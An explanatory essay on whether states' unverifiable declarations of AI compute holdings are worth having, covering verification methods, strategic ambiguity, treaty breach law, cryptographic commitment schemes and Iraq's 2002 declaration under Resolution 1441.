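# The value of AI compute declarations that cannot be verified

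## What states would declare about AI compute, and why much of it cannot be checked

An AI compute declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells other states, or an international body, what AI hardware it has and, in some proposals, what it does with that hardware. "AI compute" means the specialized chips used to train and run large AI models, together with the data centers that house the chips. Several proposals for international agreements on advanced AI start with these declarations. Other parties would check them afterwards, a process called verification.

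Much of what is needed to check a declaration does not exist yet, and part of it never will in any strict sense. Defenders say a declaration is worth having even while nobody can check it, because it replaces silence with specific claims, later evidence can show such claims to be false, and a false claim is itself a breach of the agreement. Sceptics say that a state prepared to cheat is also prepared to lie, and that candor disadvantages only honest states. Which side has the better case depends a good deal on what a declaration would contain and what prevents anyone from checking it.

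### Why the proposals count chips

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers which of these states might govern and settles on computing power because it is a physical asset, consisting of chips installed in racks inside buildings. The owner of a dataset can hardly prove that nobody has copied the file. An algorithm may be among a company's closest secrets, so even showing it to an inspector would harm the company.

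Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also choose compute, but they get there by asking which resource a state could account for with the least intrusion. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, comes from the American research institute RAND and has not gone through formal peer review. Electricity has so many uses besides AI that accounting for it would reach into the whole economy, while stored data and code take up very little space. Compute has a fairly narrow purpose and is bulky in the quantities that matter. Baker and colleagues call an AI project "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they put the leading developers of early 2025 near the hundreds of thousands.

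A limit on training is therefore, in practice, a limit on what people may do with large numbers of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust one another.

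Chips differ in computing power, so a simple count of them would mislead. A common alternative is the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of hardware as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A state that owns 30,000 chips, each half as powerful as an H100, has 15,000 H100-equivalents. Chips also differ in memory and in the speed of the links between them, so two governments could in good faith convert the same hardware at different rates. This is a reason for an agreement to fix the rates in advance.

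Other states also care about what a rival's AI systems can do, and even an accurate declaration of its chips, in any unit, would be only a rough guide to that. It would also become outdated, because the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues think rules on compute are unlikely to hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while defenses catch up. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics chips perform nearly as well as specialized AI chips, so a declaration that leaves them out omits real capacity.

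### What a declaration would contain

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies and other organizations that own or use large amounts of AI compute report two kinds of fact. Under an international agreement, the state would be responsible for these organizations, so its own declaration could be no better than the reports it collects from them.

A declaration of ownership would list sites, the number and types of chips at each, and who owns them. It might be a registry of individual chips, though Baker and colleagues regard a registry as helpful rather than strictly necessary. A declaration of use would go much further, covering the models that developers trained, the training data and code, records of how people used the models, and technical information such as how hard the hardware was working.

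Declarations of how compute is used are far more sensitive than declarations of who owns it, because model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms are an AI company's core property, and a rival who obtained them could use them immediately. Baker and colleagues would therefore let states report use only through technology that runs agreed tests on the secret material and releases little more than the result. A list of data centers is less useful to a competitor, though an enemy could in principle use it to choose targets, so any early declarations, made before the protective technology is ready, are more likely to cover ownership than use.

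Verification then tests whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing it had to include. A state can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it can describe ten data centers accurately but omit an eleventh, or list all eleven but understate the number of chips in each. Baker and colleagues divide a verifier's work into four tasks, each of which addresses a different way of cheating.

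| What a verifier must establish | How a state could cheat | What the cheating violates |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses of compute took place as described | Pass off the training of a powerful model as ordinary computing | Correctness |
| Declared uses obey the rules | Declare a forbidden use honestly and hope that nobody notices | The rules themselves |
| The declaration covers all large-scale use of declared clusters | Run an extra training job on known machines | Completeness |
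| No large undeclared cluster exists | Hide chips inside a known data center, or build a separate site | Completeness |

A cheater needs to get past only one of the four verification tasks, so Baker and colleagues infer that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations under each of the first three tasks but 30 percent under the last, a well-informed cheater would build a hidden cluster and face a 30 percent chance of detection, no matter how good the instruments at the declared sites were. This rule of thumb assumes that all four violations are about equally hard to carry out, which is doubtful here because building a secret data center is a far larger undertaking than running a secret job on existing machines.

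### Three senses of "unverifiable"

People who call a compute declaration unverifiable may mean three different things, and a single declaration can contain an example of each.

A state might declare how it used its compute, for example that the data centers on its list trained no model above the agreed size last year. Outsiders currently have no dependable way to check such a claim because, as Baker and colleagues point out, finding a data center is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. Engineers have sketched devices that would make the claim checkable if someone built them and they withstood attack.

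A claim about a known site can be partly checked. Suppose a state declares that one building holds 40,000 chips of a given type. Satellite images can confirm that the building exists, and inspectors, if the state lets them in, can count a sample of the racks. These checks leave a margin of error that better instruments can reduce but not eliminate, and small violations can go undetected within it. Baker and colleagues warn, for instance, that sensors measuring a cluster's power draw would probably miss a small AI workload among much larger ones.

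The third sense applies to the claim that nothing else exists, which inspections can disprove but never prove. Suppose a state declares twenty data centers and says it has no others. Inspectors visit all twenty, find them as described, then search two hundred more large buildings and find no AI chips. The claim is still unproven, because a hidden cluster could be in a building they did not enter. Finding one large undeclared cluster would disprove the claim, regardless of what they saw in the other buildings.

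The inspections are still worth making. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a hidden cluster at 20 percent before the search, and their search would find such a cluster four times out of five. If they find nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5 percent. A second search of the same quality would lower it to about 1 percent, but only if it could find what the first one missed. Often it could not, because a state that hid its chips well enough to defeat one search has probably hidden them from the next search of the same kind. The chance never reaches zero, but governments may not need it to. States sign agreements without proof, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90 percent confidence.

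Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in general terms. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of evidence of many kinds to prove that it lacks one. They add that chips are easier to deal with than most hidden things because the world's supply is finite, so a state cannot be secretly using any chip it has accounted for.

How much that helps depends on how well outsiders know the total. If they estimate a state's stock at 2 million H100-equivalents, give or take 10 percent, and inspectors confirm all of the 1.95 million it declares, the true total could still be as high as 2.2 million, with up to 250,000 undeclared. That would be enough for dozens of clusters of a few thousand chips, if the agreement covers clusters that small. If it covers only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, a threshold that Baker and colleagues mention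 as perhaps more practical, it would be enough for only one or two. The choice of threshold may therefore matter as much as any inspection technology in determining whether a claim of completeness is believable.

A state's stock of chips is harder to estimate when the state makes its own. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production would throw off any estimate based on known chips, although money and engineers spent on known production are not available for secret production. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips Washington still lets them purchase because China is trying to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American sales records would cover a shrinking share of a stock made up increasingly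 of domestic chips.

### How far the technology has come

Baker and colleagues sort the available and proposed verification methods into six layers. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, which would keep a protected record of what the chips do. Two use equipment outside the chips, one with taps on the network connections between them and the other with sensors for physical signals such as power use. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the intelligence services of other states.

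Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every hardware implementation problem they identified, including the ways a state might cheat. But they expect the layers that use chips, taps and sensors to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The evidence for these solutions is a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis. It suggests that nobody has found a fatal flaw on paper, but it is weaker evidence than a device withstanding a determined government's attempts to defeat it. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends largely on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

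Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify various families of agreements. For rules about what data centers compute, their approximate ratings are "No" if the rules took effect today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. The "Yes" rests on a judgment about which hardware could be ready soonest. Devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would need several years to spread through the world's stock. Without the political will to build and install the equipment, they write, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". The five years begin when states start work, so the time since 2025 has not by itself brought the "Yes" any closer.

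That rating concerns how data centers are used. Outsiders can still learn something about ownership despite the "No" for today, since Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence can already show the broad shape of a rival's investment in compute and power. The schemes behind the "Yes" assume hardware that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor, so they can show only what happens inside known data centers. To find unknown ones, states would still depend largely on their own intelligence and on inconsistencies in what the other side has declared. Five years of good engineering could therefore make most claims about use checkable while leaving the claim that no other data centers exist about as hard to check as it is now.

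The two studies disagree about whether information from personnel could be enough to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues think a full whistleblower program could in principle do so without the other layers of verification, whereas Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on personnel too unreliable to be used alone. The more cautious view seems right for a state that can threaten its engineers' families, but may be too cautious for one with a free press. The studies agree on the larger conclusion, though they are not fully independent, since the policy researcher Miles Brundage is an author of both.

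More recent work has not changed this assessment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that each can check. They distinguish verification through oversight, through proof and through infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need further research and testing before both governments could accept them.

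States have not always waited for verification before joining an arms treaty. Harack and colleagues note that governments held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had worked out how to verify it, yet accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Parties to the biological convention also use confidence-building measures, which are designed to reassure other parties, not to verify compliance. A binding limit on AI looks more like the chemical case, because a secret violation could matter a great deal. A declaration without a limit commits states to less, and the biological precedent fits it better.

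### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty obliges any state to declare its AI compute. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been discussing more modest measures. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious incidents. On 16 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

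The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention an incident channel or declaring chips. Bessent said the day after the meeting that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

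A treaty seems unlikely soon. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

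Even a working incident channel would not replace a declaration. A government would use the channel to report events it had noticed and chosen to disclose, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network. It could do so for years without disclosing any of its chips. The understanding on military AI commits the two governments to less than a declaration would, because they have published no agreed text that a later discovery could contradict.

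## How a declaration turns silence into a claim that can be proved false

A government that has never declared its AI chips can leave its rivals guessing about them. A state practices strategic ambiguity when it deliberately keeps others unsure what it has or intends because it expects to do better that way than by telling them. An honest declaration gives up some of that advantage, so anyone arguing for declarations has to account for the loss.

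### What a state gains from silence

The best-developed account of those gains is a game-theoretic model of weapons inspections in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008). A big power has advanced weapons, and a small power starts without them but can pay for a weapons program, which may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes in this model, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be someone who would attack regardless of what they learned, someone who would never attack, or an opportunist who attacks only a weak opponent.

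An unarmed state can deter the opportunist by refusing inspections, an effect known as "deterrence by doubt". In a simplified example with invented numbers, the opportunist gains 2 from an attack, loses 10 if the state turns out to be armed, and loses 3 by leaving an armed state in place. If the chance that the state is armed is 30 percent, attacking has an expected value of 2 − (0.3 × 10) = −1 and holding back has an expected value of −(0.3 × 3) = −0.9, so the opportunist holds back. If inspectors had reported that the state had no weapons, the opportunist would have attacked.

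Silence need not give away a weak state, because strong states may also have reason not to prove their strength. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a state that reveals its weapons may convince the big power that its leader would share them with terrorists, which invites the attack it hoped to deter. Armed and unarmed states can therefore both refuse, so a refusal doesn't show whether a state has weapons. Their examples include Saddam Hussein, who was ambiguous about his weapons of mass destruction both in the early 1990s, when he had them, and in the late 1990s, when he had none.

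In the model, forcing disclosure can also leave the big power worse off. When the small power cannot hide anything, it always tries to arm unless weapons are too expensive, because visible weakness is dangerous. Under full ambiguity it may arm less often, since doubt about whether it is armed already gives it some of the protection that weapons would. For some intermediate costs of arming, every type of leader in the big power is better off not knowing. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not seek them even under full disclosure, ambiguity cannot benefit the big power.

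States face similar temptations with AI compute. A state that is behind might want its rivals to suspect it has a secret cluster, and a state that is ahead might understate its lead to avoid provoking a race. A single state can face both pressures. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a nation with one adversary inclined to attack if the nation is weak and another inclined to strike before it grows strong. Whether ambiguity helps the nation depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is. The stakes are probably lower for compute, since a shortage of chips does not invite invasion as a shortage of weapons might.

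Baliga and Sjöström's inspectors reveal the truth, but a declaration that nobody can check may be a lie. A rival has reason to believe such a declaration, and it reduces ambiguity, only if the party making it would lose something by lying, apart from the penalty for the conduct the lie concealed.

### The argument in five premises

Defenders of unverifiable declarations think lying in one can hurt a state even if nobody can check the statement at the time. They want states to make falsifiable commitments, which are binding statements specific enough that a later finding could contradict them. Their argument has five premises.

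1. Silence asserts nothing that anyone can contradict. If satellites reveal a huge data center in a country that never described its holdings, its government has kept a secret but has not told a lie. This holds only where the government had no duty to speak, because missing a treaty deadline for a declaration is already a violation. A statement vague enough to fit any discovery is as safe as silence.

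2. A specific declaration rules out certain findings. For this it needs a date, quantities and fixed definitions. It also needs a completeness statement, a sentence asserting that nothing else of the declared kind exists. Without one, a newly found site merely adds to the list.

3. Some of those findings may surface later. There must be a route by which evidence could reach outsiders, such as a defecting engineer or a shipping record, and the evidence must concern the declared date. Chips found in 2030 do not disprove a declaration for 2028 unless purchase records, serial numbers or the like show that the state had them then.

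4. The contradiction is then a breach, whatever the chips were doing. This spares accusers the hardest part of their case, which is showing what the chips computed. The agreement must make accuracy a duty in its own right and must cover all chips of a given kind, not just those in forbidden use. It also needs tolerances and correction periods, so that a miscount is not treated as a lie.

5. The prospect of such a breach deters some cheating, or the breach helps other states respond. Either would be enough. Deterrence requires a would-be cheater to expect that exposure would cost more because of the lie. A response requires evidence that persuades governments other than the one that found it, and governments willing to act on it.

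Negotiators can define a chip, set a date and make accuracy an obligation in the text of an agreement, but they cannot ensure that a defector will come forward or that a coalition will be willing to impose sanctions. The premises about discovery and consequences are therefore the most doubtful.

A declaration adds little if the discovery of a secret data center would alarm other governments just as much without one. How much the discovery would alarm them without a declaration depends on what else the state has promised.

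### Voluntary reports, a duty to declare, and a cap

Where reporting is voluntary, a state can report nothing or only what it wants to show. A false figure would embarrass the government but would not break a treaty. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme for bringing chips under monitoring because some owners would refuse to take part, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their objection applies at least as strongly to figures that nobody checks.

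Voluntary reports may still be useful practice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. It recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. Reporting gives a government experience in counting its chips, which it would struggle to do for the first time in a crisis. Governments that compare reports also learn where their definitions differ.

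Declarations matter most legally when states have a binding duty to declare their compute but no limit on what they may own. Hiding a cluster then breaches only the duty to report it, so without that duty there would be no breach. The motive to lie is weaker in this case, because the state could lawfully have owned the same chips openly, but it might still lie to protect a military project or to keep rivals guessing.

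A hidden cluster may breach a cap on compute whether or not the state has made a declaration. Suppose the cap is 1 million H100-equivalents and a state declares 800,000. If it hides another 150,000, its total of 950,000 is within the cap, and only the declaration makes the hidden cluster a violation. If it hides 300,000, its total of 1.1 million breaks the cap as well. Accusers would have to measure the state's entire stock to prove that without a declaration, but with one they can add what they found to the declared figure. They can also show that the declaration was false as soon as they find one undeclared site, before counting anything else.

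The declaration adds more when the limit applies to training rather than ownership. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about 28 hours. Inspectors who arrived a week later might find only idle machines, which would prove that the declared list of machines was incomplete even though they would not prove that any forbidden training had taken place.

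A declaration adds least when the violation is flagrant. If a state under the same cap secretly built a cluster of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, other governments could justify a response without a false declaration. The false declaration would mainly make it harder for the state to claim it had misunderstood the rules.

### Two declarations from a fictional state

Drafting can decide whether a declaration is much better than silence. Suppose the fictional state of Arvenia first offers this:

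> Arvenia uses its AI computing capacity for peaceful purposes. Its major facilities are publicly known, and it has no significant capacity beyond them.

Other governments object, and Arvenia replaces it with this:

> At midnight UTC on 1 March 2028, Arvenia had AI chips totaling 400,000 H100-equivalents. They were at three sites: Port Halden (240,000), Marrick (120,000) and Lower Tarn (40,000). Annex 1 gives the coordinates of each site and the number of chips of each type there. "AI chip" means any chip listed in Annex 2, including chips in storage or out of order. Annex 2 also sets the conversion rates. "Arvenia" includes every person, company and public body under its jurisdiction, wherever their chips are. On that date, Arvenia had no other group of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents.

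| Later finding | Contradicts the vague version? | Contradicts the specific version? |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted site held 30,000 H100-equivalents in February and March 2028 | Doubtful: Arvenia can call it insignificant | Yes: the completeness statement is false |
| Marrick held 150,000 on 1 March, not 120,000 | No | Yes: the site figure and the total are false |
| A warehouse held crates of chips worth 20,000 H100-equivalents on 1 March | Doubtful: Arvenia can say that capacity means working machines | Yes: the definition covers stored chips |
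| An unlisted site held 1 million H100-equivalents on 1 March | Yes | Yes |
| The army used Port Halden to plan an invasion | Yes, unless Arvenia calls the invasion defensive | No: the declaration does not cover use |
| A new site opened in June with chips imported in May | Doubtful | No: the chips arrived after the declared date |

A big enough discovery would contradict even the vague version, but "major" and "significant" let Arvenia decide what counts after it has learned what others found. In the specific version, Arvenia sets that threshold in advance.

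The specific version makes false statements easier to catch, but it also covers less ground and makes it easier to see how to cheat without lying. Arvenia has dropped its promise about peaceful purposes, so it could now plan an invasion on its declared chips without making any sentence false. It could also exploit the definitions, for instance by designing a new chip that is not on the list in Annex 2 or by scattering chips in groups of 15.

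### How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft compares

Scher and colleagues' draft would close several of these gaps. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. Parties would update it at least every 90 days, so a cluster that opened in June could not be left off until the following year. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Finding a chip at one site when its serial number was listed at another would be evidence of a false entry or an unreported move.

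The draft also deals with some obvious excuses. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so a state could not explain a shortfall by claiming to have scrapped the hardware. Parties could not split a cluster into smaller groups to escape the threshold. Each party would also have to ensure that all clusters above the threshold within its jurisdiction were in declared facilities, which has much the same effect as the separate completeness statement that the draft lacks.

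The threshold is far below what outsiders can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A low threshold increases the number of possible findings that would contradict a register, but most of the additional ones would involve clusters that are unlikely to be found.

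Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. It lists "falsification of declarations" among the matters that protected whistleblowers could report. A party under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

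The harshest measures in that version, which include sabotage by cyber operations, are a last resort against activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence. An undeclared cluster that sat idle would not clearly qualify. Accusers could prove a breach without showing what the chips were for, but they might have to show this to justify the harshest measures.

### When falsity is a breach in law

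Whether a false declaration breaks the law depends on the agreement under which a state makes it. A government that publishes a wrong figure under a loose political understanding has violated no treaty. If a treaty requires it to submit an accurate register, the wrong figure is a violation, though perhaps a minor one.

The consequences of a violation depend on whether it is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to release other parties from obligations or to trigger stated consequences. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, gives the general rules. In the text reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African intergovernmental legal organization, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

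If a treaty exists only to exchange compute declarations, the duty to declare truthfully is plainly essential to it. Under a treaty that caps compute, a lawyer for the accused state could argue that the cap is the essential provision and the register is just bookkeeping. The accusing state would have a good reply, that no party can rely on the cap without knowing what the others own, but it would still have to win that argument. Lawyers also disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision counts as a material breach.

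Negotiators can settle most of this beforehand, because Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. They could define a knowingly false entry, or the omission of a cluster above a stated size, as a material breach. The UN Security Council did something similar in Resolution 1441, when it warned Iraq about false declarations.

Article 60 also covers treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, and it allows any of the others to suspend the treaty for itself, in whole or in part. A cap on AI compute seems to fit, since each state accepts the limit on the assumption that its rivals do too. But suspension is an awkward remedy, because it frees the honest parties to build more of what they wanted to limit. Extra inspections or the surrender of hardware would serve them better, but the treaty would have to provide for those expressly.

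Domestic law has long treated false statements as offenses in their own right, and AI companies already face such rules. Under *Article 99* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act, a company that gives authorities "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €100 million for a false answer. For developers of general-purpose AI models, the maximum rises to €15 million or 3 percent. *Article 101*, which sets those fines, lists supplying false information separately from infringing the Act's other rules.

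A regulator can punish a false answer without proving the misconduct it may conceal, and defenders of compute declarations want the same to be possible between states. Such a rule would be harder to enforce between states, because a regulator can demand documents and collect a fine, but no authority can do either to the United States or China. The Article 99 fine for false answers applies only to replies to a request, so a company that has not been asked can stay silent without incurring it. A treaty that required states to declare by a fixed date would be stricter in that respect.

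### How a state can commit to a declaration it keeps secret

A state may refuse to publish a detailed declaration because the list would show an enemy where to strike. To avoid this risk, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea fix the full text of its declaration of nuclear sites at the start and reveal it in stages as talks progress. They note that the method would suit any agreement that involves sensitive information.

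The method relies on a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string, for instance 256 bits long. The same text always produces the same string. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that share one. Arvenia could publish the string in March 2028 and the declaration in 2031. Anyone could then run the declaration through the function and compare the result with the string from 2028. A match would show that Arvenia had not changed the text since then.

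A short entry needs extra protection because an outsider could guess it. If Arvenia hashed only "Marrick: 120,000", a rival could try every number up to a million and see which hash matched. Philippe and colleagues therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing. They also add a random number from the other side, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

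With one hash for the whole declaration, Arvenia would have to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues instead lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with 151,200 points spaced about a mile apart. Each point has its own sealed entry, which either describes a site or records that there is none. The state hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single string remains, and publishes only that string. To open one entry later, the state reveals it along with about 18 other hashes, so that anyone can recompute the final string without learning about any other location. The United States or China would need about 4 million entries at the same spacing, which an ordinary computer could handle.

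Because even empty places have entries, a state can prove what it left out as well as what it included. Suppose American intelligence suspects there is a data center at certain coordinates. The United States names the coordinates, and the other government reveals only that entry. If the entry describes the site, inspectors can check the details later. If it is blank, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection. Finding a large cluster there would show that the declaration was incomplete.

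A declaration can still be false. If Arvenia omits a fourth data center, the false text will match its hash when Arvenia reveals it. The hash only prevents Arvenia from changing the text, for example by adding the data center after a newspaper has found it and claiming that the entry was there all along. Arvenia therefore has to decide what to declare before it knows what others will discover. Philippe and colleagues still rely on inspections to learn whether the declaration is true.

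The hash itself could also fail. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. A state that could do this at will might prepare two declarations with the same hash and later reveal whichever was more convenient. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them remains secure.

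Secrecy also makes it harder for later evidence to expose a false declaration. Any journalist, chip dealer or satellite analyst can notice when something does not fit a public declaration, but they cannot check evidence against a sealed one until the state opens the relevant entry. A treaty would have to treat a refusal to open an entry as a breach. Sealing does let the state keep some of the ambiguity that protects it, which may make it more willing to declare anything at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same kind of escrow for AI agreements, in which a party commits to its full account at the start and reveals it bit by bit.

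Chips change hands often enough that a sealed list of compute would soon be out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a scheme designed for a changing stock. Each time a warhead is moved or repaired, its owner sends the other side a new sealed record with a mathematical proof that the update obeys the treaty's rules. The other side can check the proof at once without seeing the record's contents, and can later ask to have selected records opened. A similar system could track transfers of AI chips, but the proofs would not reveal a chip that its owner never recorded.

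## Iraq's 2002 declaration under Resolution 1441

UN Security Council Resolution 1441 is the closest precedent for a clause that makes a false declaration a breach. In November 2002 it ordered Iraq to declare all its programs for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq declared that it had no such weapons. The United States called this a lie and invaded in March 2003 with Britain and other allies. The invading forces found no stockpiles.

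### How the resolution came to demand a declaration

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers, as a condition of the cease-fire. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, the inspectors left at the end of that year, and nobody replaced them for almost four years.

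When the United States proposed in September 2002 that Iraq make a new declaration, British Foreign Secretary Jack Straw objected that the demand would invite obfuscation and endless arguments in the Security Council, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation into the war. The Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002* adds that he expected Saddam Hussein to answer with "a massively detailed document" that would divide the Council's permanent members and delay action. Straw also worried about people in Washington who wanted to put impossible demands in the resolution so that inspectors would never deploy and the United States would have an early pretext for war.

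Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, thought the new chief inspector, Hans Blix, could audit the declaration against what the UN and the intelligence services already knew. She was confident that this would expose an "audit gap", because she thought Saddam was very unlikely to account for the missing weapons or reveal his secret holdings. Defenders of compute declarations want to use them in a similar way, but Rice took the result for granted. If Saddam had no secret holdings and no records of what had happened to the old weapons, an honest declaration would leave much the same gap.

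### Twelve thousand pages

The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 8 November 2002. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* (Kanetake, 2018) reproduces the text with a legal commentary. In paragraph 1, the Council found Iraq already in material breach of earlier resolutions, and in paragraph 2 it gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. Paragraph 3 required Iraq to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programs within 30 days. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to comply with the resolution would be a further material breach.

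Paragraph 3 required Iraq to list not just finished weapons but also components, stocks of chemical and biological agents, research sites, and any chemical, biological and nuclear programs that it said were unrelated to weapons. British officials thought inspectors might need to examine about 700 sites with both civilian and military uses. They expected many discrepancies between the declaration and UNSCOM's records, so even an honest government would have struggled to produce a flawless account in 30 days.

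Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, a day before the deadline. It ran to more than 12,000 pages in English, Russian and Arabic, and the Iraq Inquiry puts the part on ballistic missiles at about 7,000. Blix's staff found that the biological part was essentially a rearranged declaration from 1997, and that the chemical and missile parts drew heavily on declarations from 1996. Most of the new material concerned activities since 1998 that Iraq said were permitted.

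The declaration's central claim also repeated Iraq's earlier position that it had no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left in 1998 and had not designed, bought, made or stored any since. The claim was specific enough that a single hidden warhead would contradict it, and it served as Iraq's statement that the whole document was complete.

### The dispute over "and"

The "and" in paragraph 4 could mean that Iraq would be in further breach only if it both lied in the declaration and failed to comply in some other way, or that a false declaration alone would be enough. The difference mattered because Iraq might give inspectors all the access they asked for and still have submitted a false declaration.

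The US Justice Department took the second view. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, explained why in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion for the Vice President's counsel, signed by John Yoo. Yoo cited American cases going back to 1865 in which courts had read "and" as "or", or the reverse, in statutes, contracts and wills. These cases show that the reading is possible, but not that the Council intended it.

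Yoo's better argument was that requiring both conditions for a further breach would permit conduct the Council can hardly have meant to allow. Iraq could declare its weapons truthfully, then bar the inspectors and build more, or it could admit every inspector and declare nothing. Yoo also pointed to the UN press release on the resolution, which stated that "any false statement or omission" would count, although a press release is weaker evidence than the resolution itself.

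He could also have argued more simply that a false declaration meets both conditions at once, because paragraph 3 requires an accurate declaration and a false one is therefore itself a failure to comply with the resolution. Supporters of the first reading can avoid this conclusion only by adding the word "other" to paragraph 4, as Straw did on 25 November when he told Parliament that a material breach had two parts, "a failure of disclosure and other failure to comply".

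Yoo signed the opinion on 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration. A footnote states that the office had not reviewed the document and was not addressing what would count as a false statement or omission. The opinion therefore supports only the conditional conclusion that Iraq was in breach if its declaration was false. It also sets no minimum size for an omission. If any omission from the 12,000-page declaration was enough, Iraq was almost certain to be in breach whether or not it had weapons.

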